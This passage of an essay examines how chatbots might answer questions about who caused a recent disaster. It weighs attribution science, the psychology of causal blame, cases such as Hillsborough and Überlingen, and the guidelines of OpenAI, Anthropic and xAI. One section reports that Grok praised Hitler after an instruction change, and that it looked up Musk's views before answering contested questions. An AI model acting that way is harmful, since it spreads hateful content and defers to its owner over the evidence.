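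| Wildfire | Warming has made hot, dry fire weather more common in many regions | What ignited the fire, or why it reached a town |
| Thunderstorm, hail or tornado | Warmer air can supply more moisture for heavy rain | The effect on this storm's wind or hail, or on whether a tornado formed |

Inferring climate change's effect on a disaster from the trend for that type of event fails when the type is too broad. Heavy rain is getting heavier in most of the world, but anyone who applied that trend to the Italian floods would have expected an effect that 19 models did not show. The relevant trend was for spring rain in northern Italy. With narrower types, there may be too few past events to establish a trend. In many poorer countries, records are too sparse to establish one even for fairly common events.

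Citing a trend in extreme weather also fails when the disaster isn't typical. If a dam breaks after ordinary rain, a trend towards heavier rain has little to do with the flood. A chatbot therefore needs to check whether the weather itself was extreme before it mentions any such trend. The rain in Texas was plainly extreme, but there was no established trend in brief thunderstorm rain over the Hill Country to support a numerical estimate of climate change's effect.

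### Why the method does not extend to a budget cut

Climate researchers can simulate a world without emissions because the same physical laws apply there, but no such laws predict how people will adjust to a budget cut. In Texas, for example, the lead meteorologist kept two colleagues on after their shifts, so the cut in posts did not reduce the number of forecasters at work that night.

Researchers can sometimes compare many real cases instead, for example by checking across hundreds of floods whether forecast offices with more vacancies gave shorter warnings. They would have to allow for other differences, because an office that struggles to recruit may also serve an area where floods are harder to predict. A careful study could show that vacancies raise the risk on average, but not that they made a difference on a particular night, and nobody could complete it in the first week after a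 disaster.

A claim that a particular decision led to a particular harm therefore needs evidence for each step between them. For the staff cuts to have cost lives in Kerr County, all of these had to be true:

1. The cuts left a post empty that would otherwise have had someone in it.
2. Some task went undone, or someone did it worse, as a result.
3. A forecast or warning was therefore later or weaker, or failed to reach someone who needed it.
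4. With a better warning, someone would have moved people who in fact stayed where they were.
5. Those people would have reached safety in time.

The inspector general's office later confirmed the first step for three posts but found little to support the second. The whole claim can be unlikely even if each step sounds plausible. If the first step is certain and each of the other four has a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 6%.

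An inquiry can sometimes establish every step from a policy to the harm it caused. In May 2000, contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, killed seven people and made about 2,300 ill. The *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2002), by the judge Dennis O'Connor, examined the effects of the province's large cuts to its environment ministry. Because of the cuts, the province stopped testing towns' water in its own laboratories in 1996. It did not require the private laboratories that took over to report bad results to the authorities. On 17 May, a private laboratory reported contamination only to the town's water utility, whose manager concealed it. The health authorities did not tell residents to boil their water until 21 May. O'Connor concluded that with a reporting rule, they would have done so by 19 May, preventing hundreds of illnesses.

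O'Connor could say this because he had the dates of the laboratory's reports and could question the people who handled them. He also separated the cuts from the missing rule, which the government could have adopted at any level of spending. His conclusion covered only the illnesses that a warning two days earlier would have prevented. The outbreak itself began with manure washing into a well and poor treatment of the water.

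The same approach works for an individual's decision, such as the Eastlands' order sending the counsellors back to their cabins. An investigator has to identify what the person could realistically have done instead and work out what would have happened as a result. This does not establish whether the person was at fault.

Before an inquiry publishes its findings, a chatbot can use such a list to say which steps have evidence behind them. On 5 July 2025, press reports of unfilled jobs gave some support to the first step, and W. Nim Kidd's complaint about the forecast was relevant to the third, but nobody had shown that the other steps were true.

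## The case for naming responsible decisions early

Dennis O'Connor published his findings on Walkerton's water twenty months after the outbreak. Politicians and the public rarely stay interested for that long, and they often decide what to change much sooner. On 5 September 2025, two months after the flood in Texas and well before the legislature's committees issued their report, the governor signed laws that restrict youth camp cabins in floodplains and require camps to have emergency plans. Supporters of naming decisions early can argue that an answer about causes is most useful in the weeks before lawmakers act. If chatbots will discuss only the rain, the officials and companies that could have reduced the harm face fewer questions while those questions might still lead to changes.

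### Disasters as the result of choices

An earthquake, a tsunami and fires destroyed much of Lisbon in 1755. The next year, Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote to Voltaire that nature had not built 20,000 houses of six or seven storeys there, and that fewer people would have died if the residents had lived further apart.

Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner made a modern version of this argument in *Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters*, published in *Nature* in 1976. Large disasters had become more common over the previous decades, and the heaviest loss of life was in poor countries. They saw no sign that earthquakes and storms had become more frequent, so they concluded that people had become more vulnerable. Their inference is weaker today, because warming has since made some hazards worse and better reporting makes disasters look more common. But differences in vulnerability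 still explain why similar earthquakes kill thousands in one country and a handful in another.

Many disaster researchers now avoid the phrase "natural disaster". Kelman and Golding, in *Unnatural hazards*, explain that a hazard becomes a disaster only when it meets vulnerability, so "even when the hazard is from nature, the disaster is not from nature". Kelman also wrote a book called *Disaster by Choice*. The choices that lead to disaster are often made by people other than the victims. *Disaster vulnerability by demographics?* notes that people often live, or are forced to live, in places and ways that expose them to harm.

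Some climate researchers worry that their own work can hide these choices. *Stop blaming the climate for disasters* (Raju, Boyd and Otto, 2022), a short commentary, warns that blaming nature or the climate makes it easy for those who made people vulnerable to avoid responsibility, such as planners who let a poor district grow on a floodplain. Friederike Otto, who co-wrote it and co-founded World Weather Attribution, told the news agency AFP that talk of natural disasters "turns the attention away from the agency that we have as humans" (Hood, 2022, *Don't just blame climate change for weather disasters*).

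In *Politics of attributing extreme events and disasters to climate change*, Lahsen and Ribot (2022) argue that politicians may prefer to blame a crisis on climate change, while residents may prefer to hold the government to account for spending too little on protection. Lahsen, Couto and Lorenzoni (2020), in *When climate change is not blamed*, examined newspaper coverage of two national disasters in Brazil and found that local circumstances led environmental leaders and scientists to avoid stressing the role of climate change and to discourage others from doing so.

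A chatbot could make the same mistake with an accurate attribution study. "Warming made the rain about 10% heavier" may be true, but it doesn't explain why the drains were blocked. The chatbot could also make the opposite mistake and treat a mayor's neglect of the drains as an excuse for the emissions.

The view that disasters aren't natural supports discussing the decisions behind them, but it doesn't show that anyone is to blame. A town may stand on a riverbank because settlers needed a mill there in 1850. That choice is a cause of today's flood losses, but nobody alive made it, and the settlers may have broken no duty.

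### How people pick out one cause

Those who favour early naming also argue that a chatbot can't stay neutral by keeping to the physical facts. Every disaster has many necessary conditions, and people call only a few of them causes. Their choice depends partly on what they think should have happened.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when ordinary speakers and courts look for a cause, they look for something abnormal or for a free and deliberate human act. After a house fire, investigators mention the dropped cigarette and not the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Oxygen is normally present, so it doesn't explain why this house burned when others didn't. If a fire broke out in a laboratory that is supposed to exclude oxygen, an oxygen leak would be the cause. An omission can be abnormal too. If a gardener's job is to water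 the flowers and they die of thirst, people say that the gardener's failure killed them, though the neighbours didn't water them either.

What counts as abnormal depends on who is asking. *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) repeats Hart and Honoré's example of a man with stomach ulcers who gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips, while his doctor blames the ulcers. Hart and Honoré also describe a famine that a farmer blames on drought and an international food agency blames on the government's failure to store grain. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about the cause because the farmer treats the government's habits as normal, while the agency expects droughts.

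If a chatbot gives only the rainfall and the height of the river, many readers will conclude that the rain caused the deaths and that the position of the cabins was mere background. That is the farmer's choice of cause, so the answer is less neutral than it seems. But this argument has limits. Norms help decide which condition people single out, but whether each condition made a difference is a factual question. A chatbot can also list several conditions without singling one out as the cause.

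### The speeding driver and the missing pens

Psychologists have shown that disapproval affects which cause people choose even when the physical facts stay the same. Mark Alicke asked 174 psychology students to read about John, who was driving at about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone and hit another car at a junction, injuring its driver. Half read that John was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and half read that he was hurrying home to hide a vial of cocaine. Each story also included one of three other causes: oil on the road, a branch covering a stop sign, or another driver who ran the stop sign. The students completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was". The table gives the number in each group of 29 who named John.

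| Other cause in the story | John was hiding a present | John was hiding cocaine |
|---|---|---|
| Oil on the road | 19 | 28 |
| Branch over the stop sign | 16 | 24 |
| Other driver ran the stop sign | 8 | 17 |
| Total (of 87) | 43 | 69 |

The cocaine made no difference to John's speed or his brakes, but it raised the share of students who named him from 49% to 79%. In a second study, Alicke told 290 students about a man who missed a concert after four mishaps that each delayed him equally. When asked how he could have arrived on time, they tended to mention the mishap that was most his own fault. This makes it less likely that the first result arose only because students imagined a drug user driving more carelessly.

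Alicke borrows three images from the philosopher Joel Feinberg to describe what people may be looking for when they name a cause. A lantern is a cause that explains why the event happened this time. A handle is a cause people can use to change the outcome. A stain is a fault they want to pin on someone. After the Texas flood, the missing evacuation plan was a good handle regardless of who was to blame for it, because every other riverside camp could check its own plan. An answer about John's cocaine would only pin a fault on him.

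Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, found a similar pattern in a story without an accident. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors may not, and she has sent repeated reminders about the rule. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later she needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had, though each had taken one pen.

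Researchers disagree about why breaking a rule makes someone seem more like the cause. Some think moral disapproval directly distorts the judgement. Others think people look for whatever was abnormal, and that rule-breaking is only one kind of abnormality. People may also hear "Professor Smith caused the problem" as a claim about responsibility, and would answer differently if asked only whether his taking a pen made a difference. If so, part of the effect comes from the word "cause", and a chatbot could avoid some of it by writing "the pens would have lasted if either of them had left one".

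One person's fault can also make another person seem less of a cause. *Causal superseding* reports experiments that show this effect. It also appears in Alicke's data, where students rated John's causal role above 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 when the other cause was oil or a branch, but at 3.87 when the other driver had run the stop sign. A chatbot that names one culprit on the first day may therefore lead readers to overlook others before anyone has examined them.

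### Whether language models do the same

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 144 causal stories from earlier psychology papers and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each from people. In one, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs on too, and it breaks. People tend to say Billy caused it to break. The researchers compared stories with and without a given feature, such as a broken rule, to measure how much it changed the answers.

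Like people, GPT-4 and the first version of Claude tended to pick those who had broken a rule over those who had merely done something unusual. ChatGPT tended to do the opposite. When "ambiguous" was allowed as an answer alongside yes and no, even GPT-4 matched the human majority on only 43% of the stories. All these models are long out of date, so their individual results matter less than the finding that differences in training changed which cause a model picked.

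Later researchers have built harder tests of the same kind. In *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,093 stories and scored models by whether they gave the human answer. In one story, Janet forgets to oil a machine. Kate, who works in another department and has no duty to oil it, notices and does nothing, and the machine breaks. The test's correct answer is that Kate's inaction caused the breakdown. Matching human answers is a reasonable aim for a model that has to understand how people talk, but a questionable one for a model that answers questions about disasters, because a developer who trains for agreement with people may also train in the bias that Alicke found.

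Two other experiments concern blame more directly. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) studied the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful but not when it is helpful. On average, people in the study rated harmful side effects 7.62 out of 10 for intention and helpful ones 4.47. Models showed little of the Knobe effect after their first stage of training, but fine-tuning, the later stage that shapes how they respond, increased it in every model tested. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that steering reasoning models towards anger tended to raise the blame and punishment they recommended in negligence cases. With reasoning switched off, this effect weakened or reversed in some models. It is less clear whether an angry user would have the same influence, since some models hardly responded when the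 researchers tried to induce anger through the prompt.

Models also infer causes that the evidence doesn't support. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Simari and Martinez (2025) gave models 1,000 medical scenarios in which the data did not support any causal link, and every model systematically inferred one. A developer who tells a model to name responsible decisions early may therefore reinforce this tendency. None of these experiments used a real disaster with a mix of true and false reports, where a broken rule is often the easiest thing to find.

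### Hillsborough

Institutions sometimes use the weeks after a disaster to blame someone else. On 15 April 1989, a crush at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield fatally injured 97 Liverpool supporters, the last of whom died in 2021. Police had opened an exit gate to relieve pressure outside the ground. About 2,000 people came in, and many walked down a tunnel into standing areas that were already full. The police commander, David Duckenfield, told football officials that supporters had forced the gate. Four days later The Sun, under the headline "The Truth", printed false allegations that supporters had robbed the dying and attacked rescuers.

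Lord Justice Taylor, who led the public inquiry, rejected the police account within four months. He found that the main reason for the disaster was a failure of police control. But the police went on blaming supporters at the inquests, and in 1991 the jury returned verdicts of accidental death. The coroner had refused to examine what happened after 3:15 p.m. because he believed the victims had suffered their fatal injuries by then. In 1998 another judge reviewed the evidence and found no grounds for a new inquiry.

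The families of the dead kept campaigning, and documents eventually proved them right. The Hillsborough Independent Panel examined more than 450,000 pages and reported in 2012 that police had substantially amended 164 statements, removing or altering comments unfavourable to the force in 116 of them. Medical evidence also suggested that up to 41 victims might have lived with better emergency care. The High Court quashed the original inquest verdicts that December. In 2016 a new jury decided by seven votes to two that the victims were unlawfully killed, and found that the supporters' behaviour had not contributed. But another jury acquitted Duckenfield of gross negligence manslaughter in 2019.

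Hillsborough shows why outsiders shouldn't always defer to officials. A chatbot that treated the 1991 inquest verdicts as final would have repeated a conclusion that ignored much of what the Taylor inquiry had already established. It would have done better to compare the verdicts with Taylor's findings and ask why they differed. But early blame caused much of the harm that followed the disaster, and it came from people who seemed to be in a position to know. A chatbot that searched the news that week for who was responsible would have found The Sun's story. It would have needed to identify the decision responsible, which was to open the gate without closing the tunnel, and to say that the claims about supporters came from the police force that had made that decision.

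### What voters reward

Elections are supposed to help democracies learn from disasters and make better decisions. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this by comparing presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 US counties with federal disaster spending in each. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but gave no detectable reward for spending on preparedness.

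That pattern was expensive, because preparedness worked. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37. The benefits continue into later cycles, though protection wears out and future savings are worth less than present ones. Allowing for both, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar. This is an average, and the best project still unfunded might save less. Even so, between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

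One possible explanation is that voters can see a relief cheque but can't see the flood that a levee prevented. Discussing the responsible decisions early could help. If a chatbot tells people in a flooded town that the council turned down a warning system, they learn about the missing preparation when they care about it.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't value prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities supported more spending on prevention, preferred it to relief, and said they would reward candidates who pursued it. Support held up when the questions mentioned taxes or cuts elsewhere, and ballot measures on prevention passed as often as other measures. They suggest that voters may not hear about prevention spending, which gets less coverage than relief. If they are right, the case for telling voters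 about these decisions is stronger. It would still be better to tell them before a disaster, and they can learn what the council decided without being told that it is to blame for the deaths.

### Sharks and the president

Voters may also punish politicians for events that nobody could have prevented. In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people near the New Jersey coast. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels reported that President Woodrow Wilson's vote that November fell by about 3 percentage points in the four counties that depended on beach tourism, compared with the rest of the state. They took this as a sign that voters lash out blindly when they suffer.

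Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, doubted the New Jersey finding. They collected data on all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012 and found no systematic effect on presidential elections. They also repeated the New Jersey comparison of coastal and inland counties nearly 600 times, using elections without any shark attacks. A sound test should give a statistically significant result in about 5% of such cases, but this one did so in 27%, which suggests that votes in coastal counties often shift differently from those in inland ones for unrelated reasons.

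Achen and Bartels replied in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (2018) that they had never expected ordinary shark attacks to matter. The 1916 attacks left resorts with 75% of their rooms empty in high season, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. Achen and Bartels consider that blame crucial, and say that voters did not punish incumbents in two other historical cases without it. They also defend their choice of counties in detail. Their reply answers the criticism about the other 96 attacks fairly well, but it does less to answer the 600 comparisons, which show that a gap like New Jersey's can easily arise by chance. The dispute has continued in *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), which returns to the 1916 election.

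Ashworth and colleagues argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that an event can still give voters new information about a politician who didn't cause it. A flood lets residents see whether the mayor had kept the pumps working, which they couldn't have learned in a dry year. If the mayor hadn't, voting against them afterwards may be sensible.

These studies suggest that early blame is useful only if it is accurate. If Achen and Bartels are right, explicit blame can make politicians lose votes after bad luck, whether or not they deserve to. On Ashworth and colleagues' account, voters can learn something real from a disaster, but only if they know which preparations were the politician's job.

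### When early blame goes wrong

People often blame the party they already dislike. Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo tested this in 2008 by asking Americans to rank officials by their blame for the harm from Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Respondents were more likely to blame officials from the other party when told each official's party, but learning each official's job reduced this effect and led to more principled judgements. This is one of the more useful findings for AI developers because a chatbot can easily explain what an office was supposed to do. Grok's first answer about the Texas flood didn't explain who was responsible for warning the camps.

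Early blame can also fall on the wrong person. In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. Swiss air traffic control at first suggested that the Russian crew had been slow to follow instructions. Attention then turned to Peter Nielsen, the controller on duty, who had noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision. In February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash stabbed Nielsen to death. The investigators' report, published three months later, described how Nielsen had been working two stations alone at night while maintenance had disabled some of his equipment, and how his company had long tolerated such staffing. A Swiss court later convicted four of the company's employees.

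More careful coverage might not have saved Nielsen, whose killer had also sought an apology from the company. But the case shows how serious the harm can be when a named individual stands in for an organisation. Chatbots add to the danger because they answer many people separately, so no single correction can reach them all. A false accusation may also be defamatory.

The effect on witnesses is harder to judge. An employee who sees their name in a chatbot's answer may call a lawyer before talking to investigators. But organisations facing lawsuits usually call lawyers anyway. The police at Hillsborough began revising statements because they expected an official inquiry and court cases. A chatbot's accusation would probably make little difference to a large institution, but more to a night-shift worker nobody had yet named.

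### Naming a decision without declaring fault

A more moderate version of this position avoids many of these problems. A chatbot can name decisions that deserve examination, say who had the power to make them, and explain what evidence would show whether they mattered. In the days after the Texas flood, it could have written: "Kerr County declined to pay for a flood-warning system in 2017. Investigators will need to establish whether such a system would have reached the camps in time, and what the county knew about the risk." This would give residents useful information without saying that the county is at fault.

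Alicke's results give some support to this approach. John's motive had a large effect when students had to name one primary cause, but when they rated his causal role from 0 to 10, it moved the average only from 5.70 to 6.50. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that disapproval affects people's judgments more when they are asked for a single culprit. A chatbot could decline to name one and still discuss several decisions.

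Critics can fairly reply that calling a decision "worth examining" may be a polite accusation. If someone asks why 27 people died at a camp and the chatbot mentions only one official's decision, most readers will infer that the official is to blame. Which decisions the chatbot mentions also depends on norms and on the news. On 5 July 2025, a search would have found many mentions of the federal staff cuts and hardly any of the state's inspections of youth camps.

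Developers could reduce this bias by having the model answer the same questions after every disaster: who allowed people to be there, who was supposed to warn them, who was supposed to move them, and who checked that the plans worked. For Texas, those questions lead to the camp, the county, the weather service and the state inspectors, regardless of which one the user asked about. For Hillsborough, they lead to the police and the stadium's owners before the supporters. The model should also name offices instead of junior staff, and leave out a decision if it has no evidence that anyone made it.

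Even a good set of questions can only bring up decisions that somebody has reported. When users asked Grok whom to blame, few people outside Camp Mystic can have known that its leaders had sent the counsellors back to their cabins.

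## The case for reporting what others say without a verdict

A chatbot that picks out decisions worth examining is already close to accusing someone. It could leave that choice to other people by reporting only the known facts, who blames whom, and on what evidence. On 5 July 2025, a chatbot doing this would have reported W. Nim Kidd's complaint about the forecasts, attributed the figure for staff losses to a union official, and said that nobody had shown a link between the losses and the forecasts.

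The best argument for this position is that almost all the information a model has about a new disaster comes from people's statements. Naming the speaker lets readers take the speaker's interests into account. Grok instead presented the 17% figure as fact, without attributing it to the union official.

When a newspaper columnist blames a minister, other columnists disagree, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may give much the same verdict to everyone who asks. Its owner may also have a stake in the answer, as Elon Musk did when his chatbot was asked about cuts that his own department had pressed for.

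### What newsrooms do in the first hours

Journalists have long worked under similar conditions, and their written standards favour attribution. The Society of Professional Journalists, a US association, says in its code of ethics that "neither speed nor format excuses inaccuracy". It asks journalists to identify sources clearly, to update and correct a story as long as it runs, and to give people they accuse a chance to respond.

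The Associated Press has a stricter rule for unnamed sources. Its reporters may use one only for information, not for opinion or speculation, and only if the source is in a position to know. Under this rule, a report on the Air India crash could include an unnamed official's description of the cockpit recording if the official had heard it, but not the official's guess about why a pilot moved the switches.

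In 2013 the US radio programme *On the Media* published a "Breaking News Consumer's Handbook", which warns listeners that early reports will contain mistakes and asks them to notice the wording. "We are getting reports" can mean almost anything, and "we are seeking confirmation" means the newsroom doesn't have it. A chatbot that summarises ten articles in a paragraph tends to drop these phrases.

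The comparison with journalism is limited because a reporter can phone the county and ask for the duty roster, while a chatbot that is only searching the web relies on whatever checking reporters have done. It can also miscount its sources. If five articles repeat one official's remark, a careless summary will describe it as confirmed by several outlets.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published instructions that bear on contested questions. None of the companies wrote them mainly for recent disasters, so applying them to a question like "Did this policy cause these deaths?" takes some interpretation.

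The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, tells them to answer factual questions from reliable evidence and to give context on most moral questions without taking a stance (OpenAI, October 2025 edition). Users who ask about a policy's role in deaths rarely separate the factual question of what caused the deaths from the moral question of who is at fault. A model following the Model Spec would presumably have to separate the two itself.

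Where there are several perspectives, OpenAI says the model should give each one attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". On a settled scientific question, the most widely accepted view usually also has the most evidence. In the first days after a disaster, however, millions of people may accept a theory that has no evidence behind it. OpenAI doesn't explain which criterion should take priority when the two conflict. For claims about causes, it surely ought to be evidence, because otherwise the most popular rumour would get the most space.

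In the same edition, OpenAI rejects silence about polarising events, calling a refusal to discuss them "itself a form of agenda" because it favours the status quo. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. But it ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, hedged or not, and below giving a hedged right one.

That ranking doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another, so it can't settle how likely an answer must be to be right before a model should give it. Suppose a hedged right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a hedged wrong answer loses 1. The model should then answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. The penalty for a wrong accusation should probably be closer to 4 than to 1. Attributing the claim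 mostly avoids this problem, because "the union blames the cuts" is correct whatever caused the deaths, as long as the union did say so.

OpenAI also wants the model, by default, to express uncertainty in ordinary language and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, despite the evidence that a numerical range reduces trust less than verbal hedging does. Quoting World Weather Attribution's range would presumably be fine, since the number is the group's and not the model's. As a reason for the model to be more careful, OpenAI mentions the consequences to the user of relying on a wrong answer, but after a crash the person most at risk is often the one the answer names. OpenAI does recognise that danger elsewhere in the document, where it lists damaging false information about a person among the errors a model can make.

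OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, led by faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A bridge that fell an hour ago is a fair example. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults. A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what it thinks the user wants to hear. So someone who asks angrily whether the cuts killed those girls should get the same facts as someone who asks calmly. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

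The new value called "care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. Those norms could include the journalist's duty to the accused or the air accident investigator's refusal to name a cause, which would lead to different answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 wording is probably still a reasonable guide to how OpenAI would want blame for a recent disaster handled. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases, and blame for a recent disaster is a hard case.

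Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should by default offer balanced information on contested political questions and not volunteer its own opinion. This reticence applies only where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, and the constitution explicitly rejects false balance. It also discourages deliberate vagueness but allows Claude to decline openly.

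Of the three, this comes closest to the question about policy and deaths, but "ambiguous" has two meanings here. The evidence on an old controversy may be ambiguous because researchers have studied it thoroughly and found mixed results, in which case a balanced account of both sides is informative. The evidence about last night's flood is ambiguous because nobody has investigated. A balanced account can then make a guess and a denial look like two sides of a well-researched debate, and readers learn more from being told that nobody has checked the rosters.

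An earlier description of Claude's training has a similar limit. It says that since early 2024 Anthropic has trained Claude to avoid "strong partisan stances", but only on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree. Fortune (2025) reported that the company wants competing viewpoints treated with equal depth, and that it was publicising this while the Trump administration campaigned against "woke AI". Neutrality is convenient for a company in that position. This doesn't make neutrality wrong, but it is a reason to check whether a model becomes vaguer when the evidence suggests the government is to blame.

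xAI began publishing Grok's instructions in May 2025, after the chatbot had repeatedly raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. On 6 July, the day after Grok's first answers about the Texas flood, the company added a line telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Another instruction told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Two days later Grok was praising Hitler. One of the worst exchanges began with an account that seemed to celebrate the deaths of the girls at Camp Mystic. Grok commented on the account's Jewish-sounding surname, and when a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler.

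xAI deleted the line that day. In its apology on 12 July it mostly blamed other instructions, which had been active for about 16 hours, including one telling Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. So the line that drew the headlines may not have been the main cause, and the published file was an incomplete guide to what the model had been told. Users also noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI then told it to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, the company or earlier versions of Grok.

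| Text | What it implies for "Did this policy cause these deaths?" | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Treat the cause as a factual question, describe the significant views, and admit uncertainty | What to do when the popular view has little evidence |
| Anthropic's constitution | Give a balanced account while the evidence is ambiguous, and a plain answer once it is clear | Whether "ambiguous" covers evidence that nobody has gathered |
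| xAI's instructions for Grok, July 2025 | Search sources from all sides, distrust media opinion, and reach its own conclusion | How much evidence makes a claim "well substantiated" |

Only xAI's text pushes the model towards a verdict. The other two would allow it to report only who says what during the first days, but not indefinitely.

### Three answers about a bridge

Suppose a road bridge collapses on a Tuesday, killing six people. By Wednesday an opposition councillor has blamed the county's budget cuts, the county leader has blamed flood water, and a post blaming a bomb has been viewed two million times. A user asks a chatbot whether the cuts caused the collapse. One possible answer is just a list of these opinions.

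> An opposition councillor says budget cuts caused the collapse. The county leader says flood water damaged one of the piers. Some people online believe there was a bomb. Investigators have not announced a cause.

The second is also a list, but it gives the evidence for each claim.

> Nobody has established the cause yet. The councillor who blames the cuts cites a public report from last year, in which inspectors rated steel plates at the east end "poor" and asked for repairs within twelve months. The county confirms that it postponed the repairs. It isn't known whether those plates failed or whether the cuts caused the delay. The county leader blames flood water but has released no survey of the pier. The river has been below its usual level all month, though an earlier flood could have weakened the pier. Police have found no trace of explosives. A lorry was on the bridge, but its weight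 has not been published.

The third is a verdict.

> Yes. The county cut its maintenance budget and ignored a warning that the bridge needed urgent repairs. Six people died as a result.

Every sentence of the first answer is true, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. It lists the bomb beside the postponed repair as if there were similar evidence for both. The reader will probably choose the theory of whichever politician they already preferred.

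The verdict is the easiest answer to remember, and it may be right. But whether the plates failed and whether budget cuts were the reason are still open questions, and a reader can't tell which parts the county has confirmed and which the chatbot has filled in. If investigators later find that the lorry weighed twice the limit and the plates held, the verdict was false. If they find that the plates did fail, but that the county had the money and couldn't find a contractor, the verdict correctly identified the failed plates but wrongly blamed the cuts, which the user had asked about.

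The second answer remains accurate under both outcomes. It is also the only one that lists what readers should look out for next: which part broke, how heavy the lorry was, and why the county waited. But it is much longer, and some users will read only the first sentence, so that sentence must be harmless on its own.

Reporting what others say without a verdict also involves judgement. Giving the inspection report three sentences and the bomb one was a judgement, and so was treating the river's level as relevant to what the county leader had said. Removing all such judgements would mean going back to the bare list. The approach is worth defending if it withholds a verdict on the cause but still judges the evidence for each claim.

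### When balance misleads

The standard warning about balanced reporting comes from coverage of climate change. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of it. Scientists were far less evenly divided, so the reporters misinformed their readers by following the professional norm of balance.

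Newspapers have since improved. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister et al., 2021) examined 4,856 articles from five countries between 2005 and 2019 and found that about 90% represented climate science accurately. In 2018, the BBC told its staff that they did not need a climate change "denier" to balance a debate. The standard in its guidelines is "due" impartiality, which means impartiality suited to the subject and does not require equal time for everyone.

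Readers can still misjudge how much experts agree when they are given the true proportions. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Those who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at telling the issues with strong agreement from those without it, even though they had the counts. A chatbot that writes "most engineers doubt this" and then quotes one engineer for and one against may have a similar effect.

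Defenders of reporting without a verdict can answer that balance is false only when it misrepresents a consensus, and the day after a collapse there isn't one. That is true of the overall cause, but some individual claims can be assessed sooner. The bomb theory already looked weak by Wednesday, as did the cloud-seeding rumour in the week of the Texas flood. A model that lists such theories neutrally leaves out information it has about how weak they are.

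Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, has proposed a more exact test of neutrality. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) suggests that on a controversial topic, as many people as possible from each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. He calls this standard "maximum equal approval", and unlike objectivity, it can be measured.

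The test could go wrong on a question of cause. Suppose the second answer about the bridge leaves out the river's level, and 60% of both the county leader's supporters and his opponents call it fair. With the level included, approval rises to 80% among his opponents and drops to 35% among his supporters. By this test, the answer that omits a relevant fact is better. Stray asks whether people feel fairly included, not whether they agree, so the actual gap might be smaller. He also warns that it is easy to deceive people using only true facts, which the shorter answer comes close to doing. Still, the test seems better suited to the question of what the county should spend on bridges than to the question of why this one fell.

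### Whom to quote

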